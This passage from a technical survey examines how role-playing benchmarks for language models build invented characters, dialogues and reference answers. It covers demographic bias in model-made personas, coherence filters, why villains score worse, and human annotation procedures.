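These numbers depend on the choice of features. Anyone who chooses the features after reading the characters, as in this toy example, can make almost any cast look repetitive, so a builder should choose them beforehand.

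For full profiles, a model can compute the vectors, so the builder doesn't have to choose features by hand. These vectors, called embeddings, have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Profiles that share a schema also look alike because of their headings and layout, so it is better to compare one field at a time, such as life story with life story. A cast can be varied on average and still contain two near-copies, so the builder should also check each character's closest neighbour. A similarity of 0.75 is hard to interpret without a comparison, for example with the same number of characters written by people.

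Jun and colleagues used embeddings to compare the facts within each profile, and report an average similarity of 0.75 for their invented characters and 0.76 for established ones. The facts within a profile are therefore about equally varied in both groups, but these figures don't measure how much the invented characters resemble one another.

Coverage is easier to calculate when a program picks the attributes, because the builder knows every possible value. Jun and colleagues' lists contain 10 ages, 2 genders, 25 places of origin, 37 occupations, 13 levels of education, 13 types of housing, 15 family situations, 6 economic levels, 11 states of health, 30 personality descriptions and 49 story settings. These lists allow about 4.5 trillion combinations, and 102 characters can cover almost none of them.

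Single attributes and pairs are more realistic targets. If every occupation is equally likely in each draw, the expected number missing from a cast of 102 is 37 × (36/37)¹⁰², or about two. About 18 of the 74 pairs of occupation and gender would also be missing, so the cast might have a male nurse but no female one. The cast can include at most 102 of the 925 pairs of occupation and origin, or 11%. A builder who cares about a particular pair should therefore assign its values rather than draw them at random.

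The effect of variety on performance is less clear. Dai and colleagues trained a role-playing model on the 16 Avengers characters, and it scored 0.965 on characters it had not seen. Adding 18 other English-language fictional characters raised the score to 0.968, and adding the 20 invented characters instead raised it to 0.970. The difference of 0.002 between the two additions, on 78 test samples, is too small to support their conclusion that diverse training data is important, and the invented group was also slightly larger.

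### What a coherence filter can discard

Builders filter invented characters because models contradict themselves. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to check three sets of first-person life stories for contradictions. The model found at least one in 63% of the stories that Llama-3-70B had invented freely, 18% of those that a smaller model had based on real people's posts on the social network Bluesky, and 4% of the descriptions written by people. The last comparison favours the human writers, because their descriptions are only a few sentences long and leave less room for contradiction. Starting from real posts helps, but it also brings back the privacy problem that invented characters avoid. Rahimzadeh and colleagues remove account names, links and contact details, but each story is still based on a real person's life.

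A filter meant to remove impossible characters can also reject unusual ones. Rahimzadeh and colleagues give the example of a narrator who was born into a wealthy family and now wants to help immigrant parents with their living expenses. They call this a contradiction, but both facts could be true if the family lost its money. Undergraduates aged 83 and widows aged 21 are also rare, but they exist, and they make good test characters because a model cannot predict the rest of their lives.

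Jun and colleagues seem to have anticipated this. They told Claude not to rely on cultural norms or stereotypes, to accept minor tensions and to object only to clear logical contradictions. But they kept only combinations that scored at least 8, and a model could easily give a 7 to a combination with minor tensions. They don't report how many combinations the filter rejected, or which ones. If it rejected women in some occupations more often than men, the final cast would be biased even though the random draw was fair.

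A benchmark builder could keep the rejected combinations of traits and have a person read a sample. The builder could also prompt the writer model to explain an odd combination before discarding it. For example, an 83-year-old character with little schooling may have left school at 14 to work, which would also add to the character's life story.

RPEval has a similar filter later in the process. Volunteers read the characters and chose how each would feel or act in a given scenario. El Boudouri and colleagues dropped scenarios with fewer than three answers. They kept an emotion only if it got over 55% of the votes, and a yes-or-no answer only if over 70% agreed. After all filtering, 9,018 of 18,850 scenarios and 3,061 of 3,125 characters remained. The remaining scenarios favour situations in which a character is predictable, because a character torn between two duties would split the vote.

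### Whom models invent by default

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested what models add when nobody specifies a character's background. They took 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked five models to imagine the person behind each set and give that person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. Each model repeated the whole exercise ten times. The table shows average shares.

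| Model | Women | White | Agnostic | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 23.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 36.9% | 100.0% |

No model invented a Muslim or Jewish character, and Black people made up less than 1% of each model's characters. Most characters lived in large American cities and had jobs that require a good education. Conservatives made up less than 1% of the characters that the GPT and Claude models invented, but between about 33% and 43% for the two Llama models.

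The models differ widely despite their shared bias. Given the same 826 sets of answers, GPT-3.5 made almost all the characters women, while the smaller Llama model made them all men. Running a generator again doesn't correct the imbalance, because the shares hardly changed between runs. GPT-4o's share of white characters, for instance, had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers so that every person got the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait the test associates with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29.2% to 88.8% with GPT-4o and from 3.2% to 96.7% with Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to gender identity or sexual orientation, and warn that the models may be treating these identities as disorders. The other three models showed almost no such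 change.

This experiment has limits as a guide to benchmarks. GPT-4o simulated the personality answers based on a real group with an average age of about 19, which may partly explain why the invented people were so young (28 to 32 on average). The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may have different defaults. But answers about shyness and worry can hardly explain a cast that is 99% white. The psychoticism result is a strong argument for picking personality and demographics independently, as Jun and colleagues do. The writer model may still put a stereotype into the story, but it can no longer match a character's gender to undesirable traits.

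Instructions can correct the most obvious gaps. MMRole requested diversity in its prompt, and its 20 names come from many parts of the world. But a model can meet such a request with national clichés, such as a tango instructor for Argentina and a robotics graduate for Japan. The varied list of countries then hides how little the model knows about the people who live there.

In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) provide some evidence of that lack. They gave seven models a one-line instruction to answer as a particular kind of person from Bangladesh, such as a woman, a Buddhist or a supporter of one of the two main parties. The models and people who identified with each description answered the same 100 questions on politics, religion and gender, written by a sociologist. Three Bangladeshi annotators then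 rated each answer as full or partial. They rated about 87% of the human answers full, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. When Jamba answered as a Buddhist, they rated 26.7% of its answers full.

Prama and colleagues tested answers given in character rather than written profiles, and their one-line descriptions supplied much less detail than a benchmark would. The total of 2,080 answers is also consistent with only one human answer per question for each description, which would make the human figure less reliable. Still, a model that struggles to explain a land dispute as a Bangladeshi Buddhist is unlikely to write a convincing life story for that person.

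The models' answers were also more cheerful than the human ones, averaging 5.99 against 5.60 on a nine-point scale of word happiness. The models used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often, and "violence" and "corruption" less often. The five published MMRole identities are similarly cheerful and include no liar, bully or bore, although weaknesses were requested in the later expansion.

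A pleasant cast probably makes a benchmark easier. Jun and colleagues sorted their 211 characters, some invented and some established, into moral and immoral ones. All five models they tested played the immoral characters worse, by 5.89 to 9.22 points in multi-character scenes. When the researchers rewrote the moral profiles to make the same characters immoral, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89. A writer model that tends to create pleasant characters would therefore leave out the ones that current models play worst, which would raise every tested model's score.

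### Does a cast have to resemble a population?

A benchmark's characters don't have to match a real population, and some, such as RPEval's elves, have none to match. If the benchmark tests whether a model follows a profile, the builder should choose characters for what they test, which may mean including a larger share of liars, centenarians or monks than any country has. In a small benchmark, matching the population would also leave some groups too small to score separately, since a group that makes up 2% of the population would get only two characters in a hundred.

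This argument holds as long as the builder claims only that a model can follow profiles like the ones in the test. It fails if the characters stand in for people, as in a simulated survey, because the share of each kind of character then determines the result. It also fails if someone uses the average score to predict performance in a product whose users will create very different characters. Even the modest claim requires a cast that includes the kinds of character on which models do worse. For example, leaving out villains distorts a role-playing score more than including too many firefighters does.

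Benchmark builders need to state what their characters are for, and they often don't. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers with artificial personas from leading conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, and only 35% discussed how representative the personas were. Gender was an explicit attribute in 25 papers, age in 19, disability in five and sexual orientation in three. About half the papers mentioned no such attribute in the main text. The search covered only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, and many of those were about adapting a model to its users, so the percentages may not hold for role-playing benchmarks.

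Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a six-part reporting checklist. It suits invented characters well, as MMRole's show.

| Part | What to report | MMRole's invented characters |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task, the ability it measures and the setting | Conversation about images, in character |
| Population | Whom the characters represent, and by which attributes | Human society in general; gender, age and origin |
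| Data source | Where the characters come from and how the builder made them | GPT-4, with both prompts published |
| Ecological validity | Whether characters and conversations resemble real ones, and the evidence for it | A request for diversity, with no census or survey behind it |
| Reproducibility | Code, the complete set of characters and documentation | Released |
| Generalizability | Comparisons between groups, funding, ethics, the researchers' own background and known limits | An ethics statement that mentions possible bias; a ranking without scores by background |

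The vague entry under population is harmless if MMRole's scores only measure how well a model follows a profile. The lack of separate scores by background matters more, because an average over all the characters would hide the difference if a model played Henry O'Malley well and Fatima Zahra badly. Batzner and colleagues also recommend publishing every generated persona instead of a few examples. Dai and colleagues released their data, so anyone can repeat the count of artists and public servants on the full cast.

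## Generating dialogues and reference answers

Once the profiles are ready, the writer model can produce a whole test conversation in one call, or separate calls can each play one speaker and write the conversation line by line. Dai and colleagues used the first method for MMRole, and Wu and colleagues used the second for FURINA. The choice also affects the reference answers. In MMRole, the reference answer is a line that GPT-4 wrote for the character, taken from a randomly chosen turn.

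### One call or many

For conversations between a human and a character, MMRole gave GPT-4 a picture and the character's profile, and prompted it to imagine a curious person who travels through time and space to look at the picture with the character. GPT-4 wrote just under six exchanges per conversation on average. For conversations between two characters, it received both full profiles.

Generating a dialogue in a single call mainly helps consistency, because GPT-4 can write the first question to fit the last answer. Dai and colleagues argue that replying to an existing history is easier, but that dialogues built up this way are hard to keep consistent. They don't report measuring the difficulty or the consistency.

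A single call is also cheaper. Suppose that the profile and scene take up P tokens and that each of n lines takes up L. One call reads P tokens and writes nL. A simulation writes the same nL, but it rereads the profile and all the earlier lines for every new line, so it reads

nP + L × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With 20 lines of 50 tokens and a profile of 1,000, that is 29,500 tokens instead of 1,000. Many providers charge less for repeated text, but a simulation may also need extra calls to choose speakers or compare replies.

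Simulation makes it easier to stop characters from using facts they shouldn't know. A model given both profiles can easily have Sofia Rodriguez ask Henry O'Malley about his children's books before he has mentioned them. With separate calls, the builder can leave Henry's private facts out of Sofia's prompt. This works well for invented characters but less well for established ones, since a model playing Thor may have learned Iron Man's secrets in training. MMRole also gives both profiles to the tested model, so the same leak can occur in its answers.

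A single writer who produces both sides of a dialogue can also make the human too cooperative by having them ask questions that suit what the character is ready to say, which real users rarely do.

### Why a score above the reference can mislead

MMRole's judge gives one mark to the tested model's reply and another to the reference, and the score is the first divided by the second. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1.157 and GPT-4 Turbo 1.099, so both beat GPT-4's reference answers. Dai and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily make them better than GPT-4. GPT-4 had to write the whole conversation at once, while a tested model receives the history and writes a single reply.

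They ran a comparison to find out how much the pictures matter, and the results support this explanation too. For the single comments, GPT-4 also wrote just one reply to a given question, so it worked under much the same conditions as the tested models. The table shows how GPT-4, as judge, scored relevance to the picture on the 78 samples with new characters.

| Model | Single comment | Conversation with a human | Conversation between characters |
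|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.026 | 1.228 | 1.345 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without the picture | 0.575 | 1.133 | 1.084 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.009 | 1.289 | 1.392 |
| Claude 3 Opus, without the picture | 0.329 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Model trained on MMRole | 1.045 | 0.956 | 0.962 |

Under equal conditions, the two large models are almost level with the reference. They lead it by a wide margin only in the conversations. The model that Dai and colleagues trained on GPT-4's dialogues has no such lead, presumably because it learned to write lines like GPT-4's.

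The rows without the picture are stranger, because in conversations both models beat the reference on relevance to a picture they could not see. The earlier lines must have described much of it, and the reference lines can't have set a very high standard. They may have lost partly because they were short. A single comment averages 236 tokens, but an exchange in a conversation averages only about 75, including the question. A tested model writing one reply had no need to be so brief, and the judge may have preferred its fuller answer.

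### FURINA's simulation

FURINA places a test character in a scene from a book and has models act it out. The scenes come from a pool of 6,556 fragments. Each simulation proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws a scene with its background, its characters and their motivations, and adds the test character.
2. A director model chooses who speaks next or ends the conversation.
3. If a scene character is next, another model writes the line. Its prompt contains the character's own profile, the public facts about everyone else, the history and the original dialogue from the book.
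4. If the test character is next, two models each write a reply. One is the source model, which varies between simulations, and the other is the base model, always GPT-4.1.
5. A judge, also GPT-4.1, picks the criterion that best fits the moment, such as use of context or general knowledge, and compares the replies on a scale from 1 (source much better) to 5 (base much better).
6. The source model's reply enters the history if the score is 3 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4.1's reply does.

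Qwen3-235B plays both the director and the scene characters. The program steers the conversation towards criteria that have come up less often. It counts how many times each criterion has come up, and gives each a weight equal to the highest count so far, minus its own count, plus one. If three criteria have come up 2, 5 and 1 times, their weights are 4, 1 and 5, and the program prompts the next speaker to create an occasion for the third. The finished benchmark has almost 1,500 dialogues of about 20 lines each, with 7,181 turns at which to test a model.

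The selection slightly favours the source model, because that model wins ties. It favours the kind of lines GPT-4.1 rates highly much more, because all of the test character's lines had to pass GPT-4.1's judgement. On 400 samples, GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores. That is better than the two alternatives Wu and colleagues tried, but GPT-4.1 could still differ considerably from people in which lines it favours.

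Wu and colleagues later filtered the turns, keeping one for testing only if the source model's reply had beaten GPT-4.1's, so that models could still beat the baseline. They compare each tested model's reply with a new one from GPT-4.1, but only at points in the conversation where GPT-4.1 has already lost once. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a model would beat GPT-4.1 in ordinary conversation.

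Choosing the best reply at each turn doesn't necessarily produce the best conversation. In the published example, Miles Ryan, a small-town sheriff from a Nicholas Sparks novel, is on the whaling ship from *Moby-Dick*, and Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 compete to write his lines. Claude wins four of the turns with lines that are more specific than GPT-4.1's remarks about inner storms, but three of those lines mention his dead wife or his son. Each line uses the profile well on its own, but together they make Ryan bring up his tragedy too often. The scene characters also repeat themselves. The sailor Stubb says twice, in almost identical words, that the sea doesn't care how brave anyone is.

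### Matching the profile to the dialogue

Ryan's lines show too much of his profile, but dialogues also often show too little. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, examined 800 scenes from an existing Harry Potter dataset and found that 83.2% did not match the character's profile in at least one respect, such as speaking style. In their example, Hermione's profile lists four speaking styles, but the scene shows mainly two, bookish and encouraging.

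Their remedy is to change the profile to fit the dialogue. GPT-4o compares each dialogue with the profile on five points (character, style, emotion, relationship and personality) and links traits to the sentences that express them. They then remove traits that don't appear in the scene and add the emotions and relationships that do. This makes sense for their 3,552 dialogues, which were extracted from novels and scripts and should stay as they were written.

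Yu and colleagues built the method for training models, and tested it by measuring how often a model's dialogues met a minimum standard on all five points. For Qwen2-7B, 37.3% of dialogues did so before training, 38.0% after training with the original profiles and 44.7% after training with the adjusted ones. For Mistral-Nemo, the figures were 39.0%, 34.7% and 43.7%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so adjusting the profiles probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Further training on explaining which sentence expresses which trait raised the rates to 56.3% for Qwen2-7B and 47.3% for Mistral-Nemo.

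Applying the same adjustment to a benchmark would be risky. A scene can leave out a trait without contradicting it, and Hermione is still herself in a conversation where she isn't bossy. If the builder removes every unused trait, the profile describes the expected answer, and the tested model no longer has to work out which traits suit the occasion. A builder could instead keep the full profile and give the list of relevant traits only to the judge. When a line of model-written dialogue contradicts the profile, a simpler option is to rewrite the line.

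### Common faults in generated dialogue

The table lists five faults with invented examples.

| Fault | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant tone | Henry O'Malley, shown a burning barn: "Great question! There are several factors to consider." | Training as a helpful assistant |
| Overused catchphrase | Iron Man says "I am Iron Man" about a breakfast table, a bus and a dog | A short list of phrases in the profile, and a judge that rewards them |
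| Impossible knowledge | Socrates, shown a kitchen: "The microwave will be quicker." | The model's general knowledge, or another character's profile in the prompt |
| Contradiction of the profile | Luca Bianchi, aged 12: "It reminds me of my university days." | A long profile, or a generic reply |
| Identical voices | Henry and Luca both call a sunset "a testament to life's simple joys" | One model writing both speakers |

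The wording of the prompt can reduce the first fault. Dai and colleagues got better results when they told GPT-4 that it was a dedicated role-playing assistant and asked it to step into the character's shoes than when they told it that it was the character. They suggest that the first prompt worked better because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to work best as an assistant.

Generating each character's lines in a separate call doesn't guarantee distinct voices if the same model writes them all. In FURINA's whaling scene, two sailors and a modern sheriff all speak in metaphors about storms, whales and the soul.

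A reader can spot most of these faults in a single line. It is harder to notice that a character is consistently milder than the profile requires, because each mild reply is plausible by itself.

### What the persona changes in a character's decisions

In *ANIMASK* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from the persona, their term for the profile in the prompt, and how much from the model playing the character. They used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts, and tested each model for signs that these texts were in its training data. They stopped every story 50 to 70% of the way through and built the characters' personas from the text up to that point. From there, one model played all the main characters while other models managed the world and the minor characters, and no model directed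 the plot. Six models each played all 40 stories, which gave 240 replays to compare with the original continuations.

A judge model scored each version at five places in the story for mood, intensity of plot, progress towards settling the central conflict, and warmth between characters. All six models' replays averaged lower than the authors' versions on all four measures, and 23 of the 24 differences were statistically significant. For every model, the largest difference was in progress towards settling the conflict. The authors' versions gained 3.05 points on that seven-point scale over the course of the story, while the replays moved less than one point on any scale. The replays were also more alike in mood than the authors' versions.

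Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 originals resolve their central conflict. The two measures differ slightly, because a conflict can also be resolved by a character failing, but the typical replay ended in a standstill. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original, she accepts, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made it. In the replays by all six models, she neither accepts nor refuses the offer.

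In interviews during the replays, the characters still remembered who they were, and their average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined 3,846 individual decisions. For each one, they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far, and had the model choose again. A judge assigned the original and new actions to one of five levels by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, for example by force or deception. Without seeing the action, the judge also named the level that the persona called for, and a neighbouring level if the persona clearly supported it.

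The results below cover the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed the interviews. The first three columns overlap slightly and leave out a few cases, so they don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Choice without the persona already fitted it | Persona changed the choice | Model's own choice prevailed against the persona | Calls to cross a line that the character followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 17% | 6% | 64% |
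| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 16% | 9% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 7% | 11% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 18% | 6% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 16% | 11% | 79% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 16% | 8% | 87% |

So in about three out of four decisions, the model would have done something acceptable for the character without knowing the character's personality. When the persona made a difference, it usually made the character bolder. Characters fell short of what their persona called for in 20% of the decisions that required crossing a line, 8% of those that required open opposition and at most 3% of the rest. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview with a perfect score for traits, but backed down at a moment that called for force, as did the model without her persona.

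The shares in the second column are minimums, because the story so far still contained everything the character had done with the persona in place, and the model could infer some of the personality from it. Under the assumptions Zhang and colleagues make, the true share lies between these figures and the 80 to 86% of decisions in which the character acted as the persona allowed, a very wide range. The five levels are also coarse. A courteous butler and a sarcastic teenager can both press for the same thing, and the measure would miss what makes their lines different.

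There is stronger evidence that the stories drift towards being unresolved than there is for why they do. Each story has only one human continuation, and another human author might also have written something different. The lower mood and warmth appear mainly in the Chinese scripts, whose originals end happily. The same models ran the world throughout, so they could have contributed to the standstills. The personas were probably not the cause, because when GPT-5.5 played all 40 stories without them, the plots were even less intense and even less resolved.

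### Why villains come out worse

A model that holds back will have the most trouble with characters who should be played without restraint. This may help to explain why all five models that Jun and colleagues tested played immoral characters worse than moral ones. Each scene had 18 turns and three characters, and counted as immoral if at least two of the characters were immoral. The scores follow CoSER's method, which covers how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to their profiles and how good the story is.

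| Model | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.88 | 18.88 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 29.66 | 8.40 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35.04 | 29.15 | 5.89 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 26.81 | 20.28 | 6.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.82 | 35.60 | 9.22 |

Many of these scenes mix moral and immoral characters, so the gap between an entirely moral cast and an entirely immoral one is probably larger. Immoral characters might also score worse for reasons other than their morals, but rewriting moral profiles as immoral, as described earlier, lowered Qwen3-235B's score by about 22 points, which suggests that morality matters. The opposite rewrite raised its score by only 3.47 points, so rewriting may itself lower scores. If it does so equally in both directions, it accounts for about 9 points of the 22-point drop and morality for about 13, which is still more than the gap in the table.

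Preference training, in which a model learns to produce responses that people favour, seems to be part of the cause. Jun and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from before and after this stage and found that the gap grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Scores for faithfulness to the profile rose slightly in moral scenes, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 in immoral ones. The gap existed before this stage, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. Scenes of manipulation and conflict may also be harder to write.

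GPT-4o judged the scenes, and it might simply have preferred nicer characters. Jun and colleagues answer this objection with a method that makes villains more villainous. At each step, the model calculates its preferences for the next token twice, once with the full profile and once with a version from which they have removed the immoral parts. It then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted = full + α × (full − cleaned)

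With α set to 1, Qwen3-8B's score for faithfulness in immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38. If the judge simply gave nicer characters higher scores, this score should have fallen. The overall gap shrank from 6.00 to 4.50 points for Qwen3-8B and from 5.89 to 2.22 for Mistral-Small. The share of utterances flagged by a safety model also rose but stayed below 0.7%. A builder could use this method to write dialogue for villains, but it requires access to the model's token scores, which rules out many commercial models.

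### From playing a role to writing a reference

Zhang et al. and Jun et al. studied models acting in character, and neither examined reference answers. Their findings apply most directly to simulated dialogues like FURINA's, where a model also writes one character's next line from a profile and a history. But FURINA's scene characters have the book's original dialogue to imitate, which could make them bolder than the characters in ANIMASK.

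The inference is weaker for MMRole. A model that writes a whole conversation works more like an author, and it may write a threat for Thanos more readily than it would make one while playing him. GPT-4 is also much older than the models in ANIMASK, and a chat about a photograph seldom requires a character to say anything objectionable. It is reasonable to suspect that MMRole's villains are too mild, but someone would have to read their dialogue to check.

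The effect of a mild reference would depend on the scoring. MMRole's judge marks both the reference and the tested model's reply against the character's personality, so a gentle Thanos in the reference should get a low mark, and a tested model that plays him properly should score above 1. A judge that treats the reference as the correct answer would penalise the better performance.

Builders could check their references by adapting the method from ANIMASK. They would have the writer model answer each question again without the personality in the prompt, then compare that answer with the reference. If the two are similar, a tested model could match the reference without using the profile. Some of these questions still belong in a benchmark, because a kind character ought to give a kind answer even if the model would give one without the profile, but builders should know how many there are.

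## Checking the material by hand

A program can find blank fields and repeated names, but not a line that sounds right but is false, so most benchmark builders have people read at least some of the model's text. Human checking doesn't guarantee clean data, even in well-known datasets. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, cite estimates that 6.1% of the test labels are wrong in CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a test of finding relations such as who works for whom.

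Researchers reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. Most of these 314 managed quality well, but the researchers rated the effort in 30% as subpar. Few mentioned a pilot or any training for the people doing this work, and many used samples too small to give a reliable error rate.

### A procedure in seven steps

Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches. Reviewers label one batch, the builder evaluates the result, and the next batch starts only if the quality is good enough. For role-playing material, a full procedure would look like this:

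1. Write down the criteria. "Is this in character?" is too vague. Better questions are whether a line contradicts the profile and whether the character could know what it says, each with an example to accept and one to reject.
2. Run a pilot on perhaps 100 items, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the criteria.
3. Choose reviewers who know the character. For Iron Man, that means someone who knows the films and won't "correct" the profile to match the comics. For an invented character, reviewers have to study the profile first.
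4. Have at least two people label each item without seeing each other's labels.
5. Have another person settle the disagreements and record the reasons.
6. Correct or remove each faulty item, along with anything the writer model derived from it.
7. Draw a new random sample from the corrected set and check it.

MMRole and SocialBench each did some of this, and so did three benchmarks from 2026. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains dilemmas that set a character's values against ordinary ethics. GPT-4o wrote the profiles and the conflicting values, and each group of dilemmas has an easy, a medium and a hard one. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced IBA-Bench, which tests whether an assistant can infer a user's preferences from past conversations and act on them, for example by ordering soft food for someone who has just lost a wisdom tooth. GPT-5.1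 generated its tasks. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant remembers how to work with a particular user, in long dialogues written by GPT-5.4. IBA-Bench and DyadMem don't test role-playing, but they too consist of conversations that a model wrote for people it made up.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Reviewers | Disagreements | Reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
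| MMRole | Profiles and dialogues | Number not given | Not described | None |
| SocialBench | Profiles, dialogues and questions | Three for each multiple-choice question | A fourth person checks, or the question goes | None |
| RoleCDE | All 7,957 groups of dilemmas, on two points | Four, plus a leader | The leader decides | 31.77% and 7.79% sent to the leader |
| IBA-Bench | 200 of 6,962 tasks | Two | Not described | 80.2% agreement; about 10% of all tasks revised |
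| DyadMem | All 4,000 episodes once, some of them again | One main reviewer each, plus second readers | Reviewers and researchers read the passage together | 23.4% removed |

### Criteria and reviewers

The checkers also cut unnecessary explanations from MMRole's profiles, besides making the corrections described earlier. For the dialogues, Dai and colleagues list six things to remove: failed responses, languages other than Chinese and English, an assistant's tone, GPT-4's meaningless filler words, descriptions of actions or scenes, and explanations before or after the character's words.

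All six dialogue rules concern form, so a line in which Iron Man recalled being kidnapped in Iraq instead of Afghanistan would comply with them. The checkers may well have removed such lines, but the published rules didn't require it, and Dai and colleagues report no error, rejection or agreement rates. They also had four people compare pairs of model replies to 20 test questions, but this tested the judge, not the benchmark's own text.

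According to the paper, all 14,346 dialogues were filtered by hand. At an average of 369 tokens each, they come to about four million words, which would take one person roughly 275 hours to read once. A team could do that, but the paper doesn't give the team's size. A benchmark builder with little time could have three people check the 294 test samples closely and go through the training dialogues more quickly, because only the test samples affect every model's score.

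Vague criteria probably make reviewers disagree more. In IBA-Bench, two people answered three yes-or-no questions about each sampled task. They agreed 85.1% of the time on whether the task suited the user's role and changing preferences, 82.5% on whether it was coherent, and only 73.2% on whether it was reasonable, the vaguest of the three criteria.

RoleCDE's written guide conflicts with the paper's description of the check. In the paper, a label of 2 means a significant conflict of values and 0 means none, but the guide reverses these. According to the paper, reviewers did not reassess the difficulty levels in the second check, but the guide includes the order of difficulty among the criteria. These may be slips in writing up the study, but they leave it unclear on what grounds 7.79% of the groups were disputed.

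Reviewers also need the right knowledge for the text they check. SocialBench's annotators were mostly undergraduates hired through crowdsourcing companies, and no small group of students could know all 500 of its characters well. In DyadMem, four of the nine reviewers read the English dialogues alongside a translation. Reading this way is reasonable for checking whether a fact appears in a conversation, but poor for judging whether Henry O'Malley sounds like a retired Dublin firefighter.

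### Settling disagreements

Chen and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question in SocialBench if all three annotators found it valid and chose the same answer. If one disagreed, a fourth annotator checked the question, which was then revised or discarded. If two or more disagreed, it was discarded straight away.

Suppose that each annotator labels a sound question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three will accept 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the sound questions. Another 24.3% will go to the fourth annotator, and the remaining 2.8% will be discarded. If each annotator has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice, all three will miss flaws more often than this, because a convincing mistake is likely to fool them for the same reason.

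Like the voting filter in RPEval, a unanimity rule favours easy questions. Chen and colleagues went further with questions about behaviour in groups. When the options were too similar, they reduced the difficulty by making the wrong ones more obviously wrong. Some of those questions were no doubt ambiguous, but others may have been the best at separating good role-playing from adequate. Without a discard rate, nobody can tell how much this changed the test.

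In RoleCDE, any group that did not get the top label from all four reviewers went to the leader. This happened to 2,528 groups in the check for a real conflict of values and 620 in the check for validity. The leader doesn't seem to have removed any, since the finished benchmark has 23,871 dilemmas, exactly three for each of the 7,957 groups that entered the checks. Lai and colleagues describe the review as removing ambiguous or easily reconciled conflicts, so the leader may have had these rewritten or may have overruled the reviewers' doubts. They don't report how often either happened. The 31.77% from the conflict check is therefore a rate of disagreement, not rejection, and the leader alone made all 3,148 final decisions.

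Each of the four volunteers made 15,914 judgements. At one minute each, these would take about 265 hours, and few people could stay equally attentive for that long.

### Removal and the second check

DyadMem has the most complete procedure of the five. In a pilot on 100 groups of material, Tao and colleagues decided disputed cases one by one and revised the review software. Five reviewers then divided the 4,000 episodes among themselves by subject and kept 3,065. When a reviewer corrected a stored memory, the related questions and index entries also had to be changed.

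Each episode had only one main reviewer. Each reviewer worked full time for two months, or about 340 hours, which left at most 26 minutes for each of their 800 episodes. An average episode has about 17 sessions and 20 questions, and one shown in the paper has 358 turns of dialogue. A reviewer could follow up suspected errors in that time but could not read everything closely.

Three more people each checked a random sample of 500 episodes that had passed. Tao and colleagues made these samples overlap so that they could compare judgements, so the three covered fewer than 1,500 different episodes, less than half of the final set. A ninth person checked a further sample of unstated size. The paper gives no agreement rate. It also doesn't give the number of errors the second readers found, which would be the best available estimate of what the first readers had missed.

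A removal rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the removals. Removing 23.4% of the episodes could mean that the reviewers were strict or that GPT-5.4 had written many bad ones. The rate may also have varied a lot between review queues. One queue of health-related episodes shown in the paper had 633 acceptances and only 14 rejections, with other episodes still pending.

For IBA-Bench, Song and colleagues used what they learned from their sample of 200 tasks to improve the prompts and regenerate problem cases. This changed about 10% of all the tasks, or roughly 700. They describe no second sample, so the only evidence of quality is the first one, which they drew before the changes.

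### What a sample can show

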